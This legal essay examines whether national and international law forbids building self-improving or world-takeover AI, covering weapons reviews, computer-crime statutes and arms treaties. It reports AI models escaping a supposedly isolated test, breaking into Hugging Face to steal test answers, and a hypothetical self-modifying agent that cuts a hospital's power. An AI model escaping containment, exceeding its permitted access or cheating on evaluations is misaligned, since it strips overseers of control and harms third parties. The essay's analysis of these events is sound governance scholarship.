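Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes "new" under Article 36 when it changes significantly. If an army modifies its network defence software to pursue attackers into their own networks, the software needs another review, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. He rejects the idea that reviewers must monitor an AI weapon continuously. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), the Red Cross's standard guide, likewise calls for a review when a modification alters a weapon's function. Britain's defence ministry has promised to go further, with another review after any change in a system's use or capability.

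This approach suits weapons that people modify, because the engineer who makes the change can tell the lawyers. It works less well when the weapon modifies itself, since a material change may go unnoticed until the weapon has acted on it.

Australia's defence department has said it will extend reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life. Tattersall and Copeland think that code able to rewrite or repair itself warrants continuing review. They describe some of the mechanisms: locks on what the software may alter, a way for people to intervene, notices when it modifies itself, and automatic triggers for a manual review. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) also draws on cyber weapons, which evolve too, for guidance on when a learning AI tool should trigger a review.

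Locks and triggers are reliable only to the extent that they are separate from the system they control. If the AI can rewrite its own limits, or learns to change itself without setting off the notice, continuous review gives little more protection than a single review at the start.

**Refusing approval.** Lundgren and Wood doubt that a system able to rewrite its own programming or goals could ever pass legal review. Buchan reaches a similar result for some systems without a special rule. In his view, technical experts must satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may restrict it to defence, stable surroundings or direct human control, and must keep it off the battlefield if those conditions are impossible or inadequate.

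### A worked example

Suppose an army reviews an AI agent built to disable the controllers of one enemy air defence network. The lawyers approve it on day 0 for that network only. On day 10, during a war, the agent rewrites its search routine and finds controllers twice as fast. On day 20, it learns how to cross into the regional electricity company's system and switch off substations, but does not yet do so. The army's engineers notice the new ability in the logs on day 25. On day 30, the agent switches off substations, and a hospital loses power.

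On Buchan's test, the change on day 10 is probably not material, because the agent still does the same thing to the same targets. The change on day 20 clearly is material, so the approval no longer covers the agent from that day. The army does not find out until day 25. A court might excuse those five days if the army had been monitoring the agent properly, but leaving the agent running until day 30 would be hard to excuse. Under the British formula, the approval may have ended as early as day 10, since greater speed is arguably a change in capability.

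With continuous review, whether the agent stays approved depends on how the lawyers wrote the limits. If they approved a fixed list of abilities, the approval ends on day 20, and a working trigger should suspend the agent at once. If they limited only its actions, by forbidding any command to a machine outside the air defence network, the agent remains approved until it breaks that limit on day 30. The hospital's safety would then depend on a software lock working the first time the agent tested it. Limiting abilities seems much safer, although engineers would need a reliable way to detect an ability before the agent used it.

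Those who would refuse approval argue that the army should never have approved the agent on day 0, because its lawyers could not have known what the agent would become. On that view, there should be no approval to lapse on day 20. The army could still have used a version that could not learn in the field, after an ordinary review.

Article 36 requires a legal determination but does not mention an approval or its expiry. Each state decides how to turn the determination into permission to use a weapon. A valid approval would not make the blackout lawful, because every attack must separately meet the rules on civilian targets, excessive harm and precautions.

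### The Red Cross and its critics

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, mainly because those effects may be indiscriminate. An AI weapon that rewrote itself freely in the field would be an obvious candidate for this ban. The ICRC also wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area and duration.

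In a March paper, the ICRC (2026) acknowledges that armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It worries that armies are loosening these constraints while adding AI to target selection. In June, the ICRC (2026) urged states to use that year's review conference to open negotiations on a new protocol.

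Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor and former legal adviser to American commanders, argues in his chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's book that the ordinary standard of review is enough, provided that the state can keep gathering data on the weapon and keep it within the law. His reason is that states do not agree on how much human control a weapon needs. He adds that rigorous reviews can track what a system continues to learn, and that proposed bans are unlikely to succeed when armies already use autonomous weapons successfully.

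Jensen is probably right that a competent reviewer could stop Case A's system under existing law, because an army may not use a weapon whose effects it cannot limit. But his condition asks a lot of governments when so few are known to review weapons at all, and when each judges its own weapons in secret. Under a ban, someone would still have to decide how much prediction is "sufficient". The main advantage of a ban is that other states could hold a government to an agreed rule instead of trusting a review they cannot read.

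### Research and private builders

The law of armed conflict governs how people fight once a conflict exists and does not by itself ban research. Article 36 applies in peacetime, but it requires a state to assess a weapon's future use, not to stop developing it. A government could find that Case A's system would be unlawful in all circumstances, keep it in a laboratory and still comply with Article 36.

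Buchan reads the duty to ensure respect for the law more widely. He thinks it requires states to prevent private actors on their territory from developing or supplying weapons that cannot comply with the law, such as indiscriminate computer software. On his view, a government might have to stop the private group in Case C, which has announced that it will take over the world, if the group's AI counts as a weapon of warfare.

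In Case B, the company that trains a general model for ordinary customers does not have to conduct a weapons review. A defence ministry must conduct one if it considers buying the model for attack, and Lawand warns that a buyer may not simply rely on the seller's opinion that a weapon is lawful. Article 36 binds states, so neither the company's engineers nor the group in Case C can violate it. Any criminal charge against them for building the system would have to be based on another body of law.

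## Whether building it is a crime under national law

Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that any publicly declared attempt to build a system able to take over the world "would be illegal" in the builders' own country. The main computer-crime statutes do not mention self-improving AI, so a prosecutor would have to use offences aimed at hackers and malware authors. Some require a break-in, some apply once a person makes a tool for one, and a few cover almost any preparation. They also differ in what the accused must have intended or known.

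### Breaking into computers

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of the federal criminal code. It punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Its provision on damage has three grades. The most serious covers someone who knowingly sends a program or command and "intentionally causes damage" by doing so. The middle grade covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage. The lowest grade also requires intentional access, but the prosecutor need not prove any state of mind about the damage. Nearly every computer on the internet is a protected computer.

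A person who trains a model on his own machines has done none of this, however dangerous the model is. The act also punishes attempts and conspiracies. For an attempt, American courts generally require an intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, while a conspiracy requires an agreement to commit it. Prosecutors can bring either charge before anyone has broken into anything, but only if the accused were planning a break-in.

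The basic hacking offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly requires that the accused intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. In a 2003 article in the *New York University Law Review*, the law professor Orin Kerr observed that most American statutes on unauthorised access also require the accused to know both that they are gaining access and that it is unauthorised. Defendants who disputed their state of mind had usually admitted knowing that they had no permission to get in, and denied only that they had meant to do damage.

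### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris used that defence. As a first-year graduate student at Cornell, he wrote an early "worm", a program that spreads across the internet by itself, to show how weak network security was. On 2 November 1988 he released it from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. Morris meant the worm to use little computer time, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy before copying itself there. He feared that other programmers would block it by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often it would check. Machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

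In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that the CFAA required intent to gain access, but not intent to cause damage. Morris had argued that he never intended to stop anyone from using a computer. A 1984 version of the provision had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but Congress rewrote it in 1986 and put "intentionally" before the access alone. The court upheld his conviction, for which he had received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

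Congress has since rewritten the provision again, into the three grades above, but the two lower grades follow the same pattern. Anyone who deliberately sends an AI into other people's computers can therefore be guilty even if it does far more damage than he expected. Good motives would not be a defense either. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss projects to build a beneficial AI that would take power over the world. A group that planned to hack power stations for the benefit of humanity would still intend to hack them.

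*Morris* is much less useful against a builder who never meant the program to enter anyone else's computer. The Second Circuit relied partly on a Senate report that said Congress wanted to punish intentional access, not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

### Making the tools

In 2018, several countries already outlawed more than the spreading of viruses, contrary to what Turchin and Denkenberger concede. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its parties to make it a crime to produce a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" offences such as hacking and sabotage, if the producer acts "with intent that it be used" for such an offence. However, parties may opt out of much of the article. The article does not cover programs made for other purposes, such as authorised security testing.

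The drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but they thought prosecutors would find this almost impossible to prove. They also rejected covering every program that a criminal might find useful, and compromised on programs designed "primarily" for crime.

Britain goes further. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, it is an offence to make or adapt "any article intending it to be used" for a computer crime. An article can be a program or data, and it need not be mainly a hacking tool. It is also an offence to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for such a crime, even without intending that use. The maximum sentence is two years.

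Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, which dates from 2007, punishes anyone who prepares a hacking offence by producing a program whose purpose is to commit one. People who used hacking tools in legitimate work challenged the law, and in 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the law covers a program only if its developer made or modified it for criminal use, not merely because it is suitable for crime. This intention must show outwardly, for instance in the program's design or advertising.

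The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, has a rule much like the Budapest Convention's. It takes effect only 90 days after the fortieth state joins. It will then require governments to pass laws, but will not create crimes by itself.

The 2018 concession is more accurate for the United States, because the CFAA contains no general offence of making malware. When the United States joined the Budapest Convention, it reserved the right not to criminalise making programs meant to damage data or disrupt systems. An American who writes a sabotage program and keeps it on his own computer has probably not violated the CFAA until he takes a substantial step towards using it.

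The law can therefore apply to someone with a criminal purpose earlier than Turchin and Denkenberger recognise. But their suggestion that developing any self-improving AI may be a cybercrime "even before it starts" is too broad, because the offences of making a tool all require that purpose.

### Serious damage and terrorism

Since 2015, section 3ZA of the British act has covered unauthorised acts that cause serious damage or create "a significant risk" of it. The damage may be to the economy, environment or national security of any country, or to human welfare, which includes supplies of money, food, water and energy. The person must intend the damage or be reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life for the most serious kinds of damage.

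This offence requires an act on a computer that the person *knows* to be unauthorised. A company is authorised to use the machines in its own data centre, so a reckless AI developer could create an enormous risk there without committing the offence.

Terrorism law can apply at an earlier stage. Britain's definition of terrorism includes action "designed seriously to interfere with or seriously to disrupt an electronic system" if it aims to influence a government or intimidate the public and serves a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, a person who intends to commit such an act and engages in "any conduct in preparation" for it can go to prison for life. Renting computers to train an AI could be enough. American law is narrower, but it treats some of the CFAA's damage offences as federal crimes of terrorism if the offender meant to coerce a government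 or retaliate against it.

### The declared group and the company

Case C, the group with the declared plan, could be guilty under several of these laws. In Britain it would commit the section 3A offence as soon as it made any program or data, including the weights of a half-trained model, that it intended someone to use for hacking. A German court would look for outward signs of a criminal purpose, and a public announcement might be one. In the United States, members who agreed to break into power companies would probably have conspired to violate the CFAA long before their AI worked. Showing that the plan was hopeless would not help them much, since British and American courts generally convict people of attempting crimes that turn out to be impossible.

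However, the announcement is only evidence of intent, and a jury might take it for a boast, especially from a technology company. "We will take over the world" does not specify a method, so the group might claim that it meant to get rich, persuade voters or sell a product that everyone needs. Prosecutors would want messages, plans or training data showing that the group intended to break into computers. If its aim was only to make money, the terrorism offences would probably not apply.

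Making the same plan in private would also be a crime, though a harder one to prove. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that the leaders of such a project might work in secret because they fear a foreign strike. Their premise is roughly right about Case C because of what the group intends to do, and the declaration mainly helps the prosecutor.

Nobody at the commercial developer in Case B is planning an offence. The engineers can build the model without committing any of these crimes, even if they know exactly what it could do to a power grid.

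Selling the model is a little riskier. The British supply offence requires only a belief that someone is likely to use the article for a computer crime, and a company with millions of customers surely believes that a few will try. Read literally, the offence would apply to anyone who sells laptops. Guidance for English prosecutors avoids this result by directing them to consider whether a product is on general sale through legitimate channels and widely used for lawful purposes. A company that restricts hacking requests is in a stronger position, but it would face a much greater risk of prosecution if it lifted those restrictions for a customer it suspected of planning an attack.

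The engineers in Case A work for a government, and the CFAA exempts lawfully authorised intelligence activity. The rival could charge them under its own law, as the United States has charged Russian and Chinese military hackers, but the rival would probably be unable to arrest them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI, a company much like the one in Case B, lost control of its models. It was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment meant to be isolated, according to City & State PA (2026). The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California later alleged that about 700 autonomous agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

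Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. It concluded that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the answers. The only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with such tests. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until well after the threat had passed and the FBI knew about it, according to Reuters' *Alabama launches probe into OpenAI after Hugging Face breach*.

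In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the CFAA and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, which he described as another experiment that escaped the lab.

But Morris released his worm deliberately, and he had designed it to enter computers he had no right to use. He misjudged how fast it would copy itself. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted the models to enter Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff wanted them to attack targets inside the test, which they were entitled to do.

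Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, still consider a case against OpenAI plausible. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point out that OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards, set the models to exploit software flaws and left one restricted link to the outside world. A prosecutor could call this reckless disregard of a known risk, the standard for the CFAA's middle grade of damage offence. The lawyers cite *Morris* and a 2021 decision that let a claim against Porsche proceed after a remote software update unintentionally damaged a car.

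Their argument is stronger on damage than on access. The middle grade requires recklessness about damage but *intentional* access to a computer without authorization. Morris and Porsche both meant to reach the computers they damaged. Carelessly letting an AI get loose is different from using it to enter Hugging Face, and recklessness about access does not satisfy the statute. A civil suit under the CFAA would face the same problem, because the victim must show that someone violated the act. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI causes the intrusion.

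A court cannot convict a program, though it might look for intent in the AI, whose actions were plainly directed at getting into Hugging Face. American companies can be criminally liable for what their employees do at work, but a court would have to extend that rule a long way to cover software. Otherwise the prosecutor needs a person who knew about the intrusion. An engineer who saw the agents inside Hugging Face's systems and let them continue would be a plausible defendant.

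A manager who started another test while almost certain that the agents would escape might be one too. English juries may infer intention from near-certainty, and an American jury might do the same. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This makes it harder for the company to claim surprise next time, but it is far from proof that anyone expected a particular test to fail.

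The incidents that Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards look even harder to prosecute. Its models entered the systems of three outside organisations because a mistake in the test settings had left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told they had no internet access. This resembles the careless access that Congress chose not to punish.

Cohen and colleagues also point to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order may lead to more cases, but it cannot change what prosecutors must prove.

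### Lawsuits and investigations

Many officials and legal experts want AI companies to face consequences for such break-ins, but existing law may offer no clear answer, according to Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). So far, states have mostly used consumer-protection law. In August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law" and told it to stop the kind of testing that led to the hack until it could show that it could test safely. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer-protection laws. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt OpenAI's work on frontier models unless outsiders oversaw it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

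California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it endangered the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims that OpenAI violated its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, partly because it could put critical infrastructure at risk. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and it seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

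OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations, and none of these state actions is a criminal prosecution.

The nuisance claim matters for the 2018 premise because it is about development and testing. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the social value, and it does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face. If the state wins, a judge could restrict how a company builds a model before any customer has used it. The ruling would be against unsafe development, so a company with better safeguards could still build the same model.

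### Rules for dangerous models

Newer laws regulate powerful AI without calling it a weapon or requiring proof of a criminal purpose. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These companies must test their models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

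The act's preamble lists risks similar to those feared in the 2018 passage, including offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. None of this makes the model illegal. The act also excludes AI systems that serve only military purposes, so it would not apply to Case A.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The plan must cover models used only inside the company, where most self-improvement takes place. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

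California's definition of catastrophic risk avoids the problem of intent in the Hugging Face case, because nobody has to decide what the AI intended or find a guilty engineer. It covers a model that, without meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". However, the definition only covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the known effects of the July break-in were far smaller.

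New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature's original June 2025 version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a text much closer to California's.

The company in Case B could comply with all these laws and keep building its model. The group in Case C would probably use too little computing power for any of them to apply.

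### Bans that depend on the outcome

None of these laws forbids building a superintelligence. Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, and some define the banned technology as whatever could lead to human extinction. In a 2025 post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a technology lawyer objects that officials could not enforce such a ban in time, because they would not know for certain that a system was covered until it had caused the extinction the ban was meant to prevent.

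Murder is defined by its outcome, but the police can arrest someone who is preparing one. A ban on AI that could destroy humanity, though also defined by an outcome, might likewise cover anyone who tries to build it. This would work against Case C if prosecutors could prove what the group wanted, but it would fail against Case B, where everyone may sincerely believe that the model is safe.

The lawyer proposes banning measurable steps towards the catastrophe and punishing companies that take them, whatever they intended. Nuclear and missile rules set such limits. Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, and missile export rules use a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres. An AI law might limit a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or deceive people systematically, though the lawyer offers these only as illustrations. European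 data-protection law already allows fines for poor security even if nobody has deliberately broken in. American export-control law is a weaker precedent than the post suggests, because the government can impose civil penalties without proving intent but must prove wilfulness to send anyone to prison.

Measurable limits can also fail to serve their purpose. An article summarised on the Institute for Law & AI's page *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this the "governance misspecification problem" and discusses computing thresholds as an example. In January 2025 the US government announced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but abandoned them that May, before companies had to comply. Self-improvement makes such a threshold less reliable, because an AI that finds better training methods could produce a more dangerous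 successor with less computing power.

Defenders of a loosely worded ban reply that it could do some good even if companies found ways around it. Most researchers want to publish their work and stay within the law, so many might leave the field if building superintelligence were a crime. The lawyer thinks a ban that companies can mostly avoid is not good enough when the danger is extinction. He or she compares it to tax law, which multinationals obey to the letter while paying far less than legislators intended.

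Limits on a model's abilities would be harder to get around than limits on computing power, but someone would have to test each model to see whether it exceeded them. OpenAI was running a test of this kind when its models broke into Hugging Face.

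## Whether international law forbids a state to build it

In Case A, a government builds an AI to seize a rival's power grid, banks and communications. The government has little to fear from its own prosecutors, so any ban would have to come from international law. Turchin and Denkenberger call such a project illegal at home but only provocative abroad, and they do not claim that international law bans it. Their caution seems right, because a state may build almost any weapon it has not agreed to give up.

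### The rule on armaments

In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice (1986) held that international law limits any state's "level of armaments" only through rules that state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". The United States had mined Nicaragua's harbours and armed rebels against its government. One of its complaints was that Nicaragua had built up excessive forces and that this proved its aggressive intent. The Court called this complaint irrelevant because of the rule on armaments.

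The rival in Case A might similarly argue that nobody needs such an AI for defence and that building one proves an intention to attack. Under the 1986 rule, neither point would make the project unlawful.

Ten years later, the International Court of Justice (1996) advised the UN General Assembly on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Its advisory opinion carries authority but is not binding. The judges accepted that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation and that no one can contain their effects in space or time. They still looked for a specific prohibition, because states make weapons unlawful by prohibiting them, and a weapon does not need prior authorisation. This weakens a reply the rival could make, that the Court had ordinary tanks and soldiers in mind in the earlier case and that a weapon able to escape its makers is a different matter.

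By eleven votes to three, the judges found no comprehensive and universal ban on the threat or use of nuclear weapons. They thought that using such weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state defending itself when its survival was at stake. Those limits apply to use, and the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. If owning a weapon that could destroy civilisation is not illegal for that reason alone, then danger alone does not make it illegal to build a self-improving AI.

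The words "or otherwise" allow for limits outside treaties. Customary law could provide one, but only if states generally refrained from building AI weapons because they believed the law required it. There is little sign of that. The UN Security Council could also impose a limit, since UN members have agreed to carry out its binding decisions. After the 1991 Gulf War, it ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and not to develop nuclear ones. It could give Case A's government a similar order, but the states most likely to build such a weapon include the United States, China and Russia, and each can veto such an order.

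### How states ban a weapon

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons. The ban depends on purpose and covers any germ or toxin whose type or amount cannot be justified by a peaceful use, such as preventing disease, so a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine. An AI treaty with the same test would forbid Case A but allow Case B, in which a company trains an equally capable model for ordinary customers. The AI treaty would be harder to enforce, because an inspector may notice that a laboratory holds far more anthrax than it needs for vaccines, but a file of model weights can look the same whatever its owner plans to do with it.

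The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bans nuclear weapons for only some of its parties. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had all tested a bomb before 1967, and the treaty lets them keep their weapons while they negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other parties promise not to make or acquire any, and they accept inspections. India never joined, so it did not violate the treaty when it tested bombs in 1998. A newer treaty, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons for all its parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

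As of late 2026, no treaty bans developing or possessing AI weapons or cyber weapons. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have not produced one, and the UN Convention against Cybercrime deals with crime rather than military activity. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024, does not cover national defence.

### When a weapon becomes a threat

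Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it, so a state can break it without attacking anyone. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be unlawful. A state may not, for example, threaten force to take another state's territory or to make it follow a particular political or economic path. But it may signal that it has certain weapons and would use them to defend itself if attacked, provided that using them would be lawful.

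Some governments argued before the Court that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat. The Court agreed that possession may suggest that a state is prepared to use them, and that deterrence works only if the intention to use them is credible. But it did not hold that possession or deterrence is unlawful in itself. Whether either is an unlawful threat depends on the use of force that the state envisages. It is unlawful if that force would be directed against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or against the purposes of the UN, or if the force, though meant for defence, would inevitably be unnecessary or disproportionate.

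This test is difficult to apply to a nuclear arsenal, because its owner can always say it is for defence. Case A's system is easier to judge, because its makers designed it to take over another country's infrastructure. A rival could argue that possessing such a system is a threat even if possessing a nuclear missile is not. However, disabling an enemy's power grid can sometimes be lawful in a defensive war, so even this system may have a lawful use. The rival would also have to show that the government had signalled something.

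Rule 70 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the Court's reasoning to cyberspace. Under it, a cyber operation, or a threat to carry one out, is an unlawful threat of force if the threatened action would be an unlawful use of force. The manual is a non-binding academic text (Congressional Research Service, 2024), but Canada and Estonia have said that cyber operations can amount to a threat of force, according to CCDCOE's *Use of force*.

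In their commentary on the rule, first published in 2013, the Tallinn experts explain that a threat must communicate something, openly or by implication. In their example, which is very close to Case A, two states are on bad terms and one aggressively develops the ability to carry out massive cyber operations against the other. Acquiring the ability is not a threat, but the state violates the rule if its leader announces that it will use the ability against the other state, even on some condition.

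### Case A in secret and in public

If the government plans an unlawful attack but builds the system in a secret data centre and denies that the project exists, it has not made a threat, because it has communicated nothing to the rival. This remains true even if the rival's spies find the data centre and the rival has good reason to be alarmed.

If the government deliberately let its rival discover the system to make the rival give way in a border dispute, however, the leak could be an implied threat. This would be hard to prove. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice was not persuaded that American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's borders were an unlawful threat of force, although they were far more visible than a data centre.

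**Now suppose the government announces the system and makes demands.** Its president says on television that the AI will shut down the rival's power stations unless the rival hands over a disputed province within a week. This is almost exactly the Court's example of threatening force to gain territory. Whether the shutdown would be a use of force depends on the damage it would do. If it would be, the government breaks Article 2(4) by making the threat, even if the rival gives in and the power stays on.

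An arbitration tribunal reached a similar conclusion about a much smaller threat. In 2000 Surinamese patrol boats ordered an oil rig to leave disputed waters within 12 hours and warned its crew that "the consequences will be yours". Nobody fired a shot, but in 2007 the tribunal held that Suriname had unlawfully threatened force against Guyana, which had licensed the drilling.

The government might make its announcement before the AI works. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether a state breaks the rule if it clearly cannot carry out its threat, or clearly does not intend to. They thought inability would matter less in cyberspace, where a state's power depends less on its size and wealth and is therefore harder for outsiders to judge. The rival would have trouble telling a half-trained model from a finished one, so a bluff could be just as coercive as a real threat.

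The government could also announce the system without making demands. In 2013 Britain's defence secretary announced that the country was building the ability to strike in cyberspace, and this does not seem to have violated Article 2(4). If Case A's president said only that the AI would be used to respond to an invasion, this could be lawful deterrence, but only if the planned response were itself lawful. The Court said in its 1996 opinion that if using a weapon in a certain way would violate humanitarian law, threatening to use it that way violates that law too. A threat to respond to an invasion by seizing every hospital, bank and power station in the invader's country would therefore violate humanitarian law.

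A declaration therefore matters more in international law than in domestic criminal law, where it is mainly evidence of a plan. Under international law, communicating the threat is itself the violation, and a government that keeps the same plan secret does not commit it. This gives governments some reason to keep quiet, even though a secret project may be more dangerous. But the rule is meant to protect states from coercion, and a government cannot coerce a rival that knows nothing of its plan.

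In Case C, a private group announces that it will build an AI to take over the world. Article 2(4) binds UN members in "their international relations". The group is not a state, so the article does not bind it, even though its announcement sounds more like a threat than anything in the other two cases. The announcement would become a state's threat only if a government were legally responsible for it, for example because the government had told the group to make it. The company in Case B signals no readiness to use force.

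### Preparing a war of aggression

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, leaders can go to prison for the crime of aggression. The definition includes "planning" and "preparation", but the official elements of the crime also require that a state has committed an act of aggression, meaning a use of armed force that violates the UN Charter. The violation must be manifest by its character, gravity and scale. Under these elements, a president who orders Case A's system does not commit the crime unless such an act takes place. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders of planning aggressive wars, but Germany had gone on to fight them.

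If Case A's president orders the system in 2027 and the government cancels it in 2029, nobody has committed the crime of aggression. If the government instead uses it for an attack grave enough to count as aggression, the president's order can be part of the crime. The statute also punishes attempts, but only once someone has started to carry out the crime, and building a weapon would normally count only as preparation.

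The crime of aggression applies only to people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. It would almost certainly not cover the engineers, the company in Case B or the group in Case C. The International Criminal Court also cannot try nationals of states that are not parties to its statute for aggression unless the Security Council refers the situation to it. The United States, China and Russia are not parties.

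### The UN's voluntary norms

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime, and the General Assembly called on states to be guided by them. Three of the norms are about critical infrastructure. A state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages such infrastructure or disrupts its services to the public. It should protect its own critical infrastructure. It should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack.

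These norms apply to Case A's system when the government uses it. A fourth norm, that states should try to prevent the proliferation of malicious tools, comes slightly closer to covering the building stage. But a government that keeps such a tool in its own data centre has not spread it to anyone.

Breaking one of these norms is not unlawful in itself, because states adopted them as non-binding. A government that ignores a request to help a hospital under cyberattack breaks a norm but may break no law. If the government itself wrecked the hospital's electricity supply, it would probably break the law as well, but only because another rule already forbids the attack. The norm against damaging infrastructure covers only conduct that already violates a state's international obligations. The norms might eventually become binding custom if states consistently followed them and came to regard them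 as law.

An international ban seems some way off. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* describes uneven compliance with cyber norms and little accountability for violations. When a UN working group discussed AI-enabled cyber threats, the European Union and several developing countries wanted to prioritize them. The United States and Israel opposed discussing them in depth because they considered the subject outside the group's mandate. The two AI bodies that the UN announced in 2025, a scientific panel and a global dialogue, have no enforcement powers.

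The article argues that states can deal with AI under the existing norms, because these concern behaviour and intent. The norms can therefore cover an attack by a kind of AI that nobody had thought of in 2015. For the same reason, they barely apply to a system that nobody has used yet.

### A peace treaty and a ban on AI weapons

A new treaty could make building the system unlawful. In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) propose a peace treaty. Drawing on Turchin and Denkenberger's account of how an AI might arm itself, they worry that a superintelligence could wage war for a government or for itself. Their treaty would commit states not to declare or engage in war with one another, including cyber war and AI-assisted war. States would take complaints to the UN, and an optional protocol would cover civil wars. The treaty would take effect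 once 40 states had ratified it.

The peace treaty is mainly about waging war, so Carayannis and Draper also propose a separate Cyberweapons and AI Convention. In its main clause, copied from the Biological Weapons Convention, parties would promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep cyberweapons, including AI cyberweapons, or "AGI or artificial superintelligence weapons". This would forbid Case A as soon as development began. It would probably not affect Case B, since the company's general model is not a weapon. A government could therefore let a company develop the model, then adapt it for attack only at the last moment.

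The main objection is that governments would sign the convention and then break it. Carayannis and Draper take this seriously and respond with Mantilla's study, based on American and British archives, of why the two countries joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Mantilla found that officials were partly pursuing their countries' interests, but also cared about public opinion and being seen as civilised. Carayannis and Draper think similar pressures could lead states to accept their treaties. They add that violations of the biological and chemical weapons treaties have been rare.

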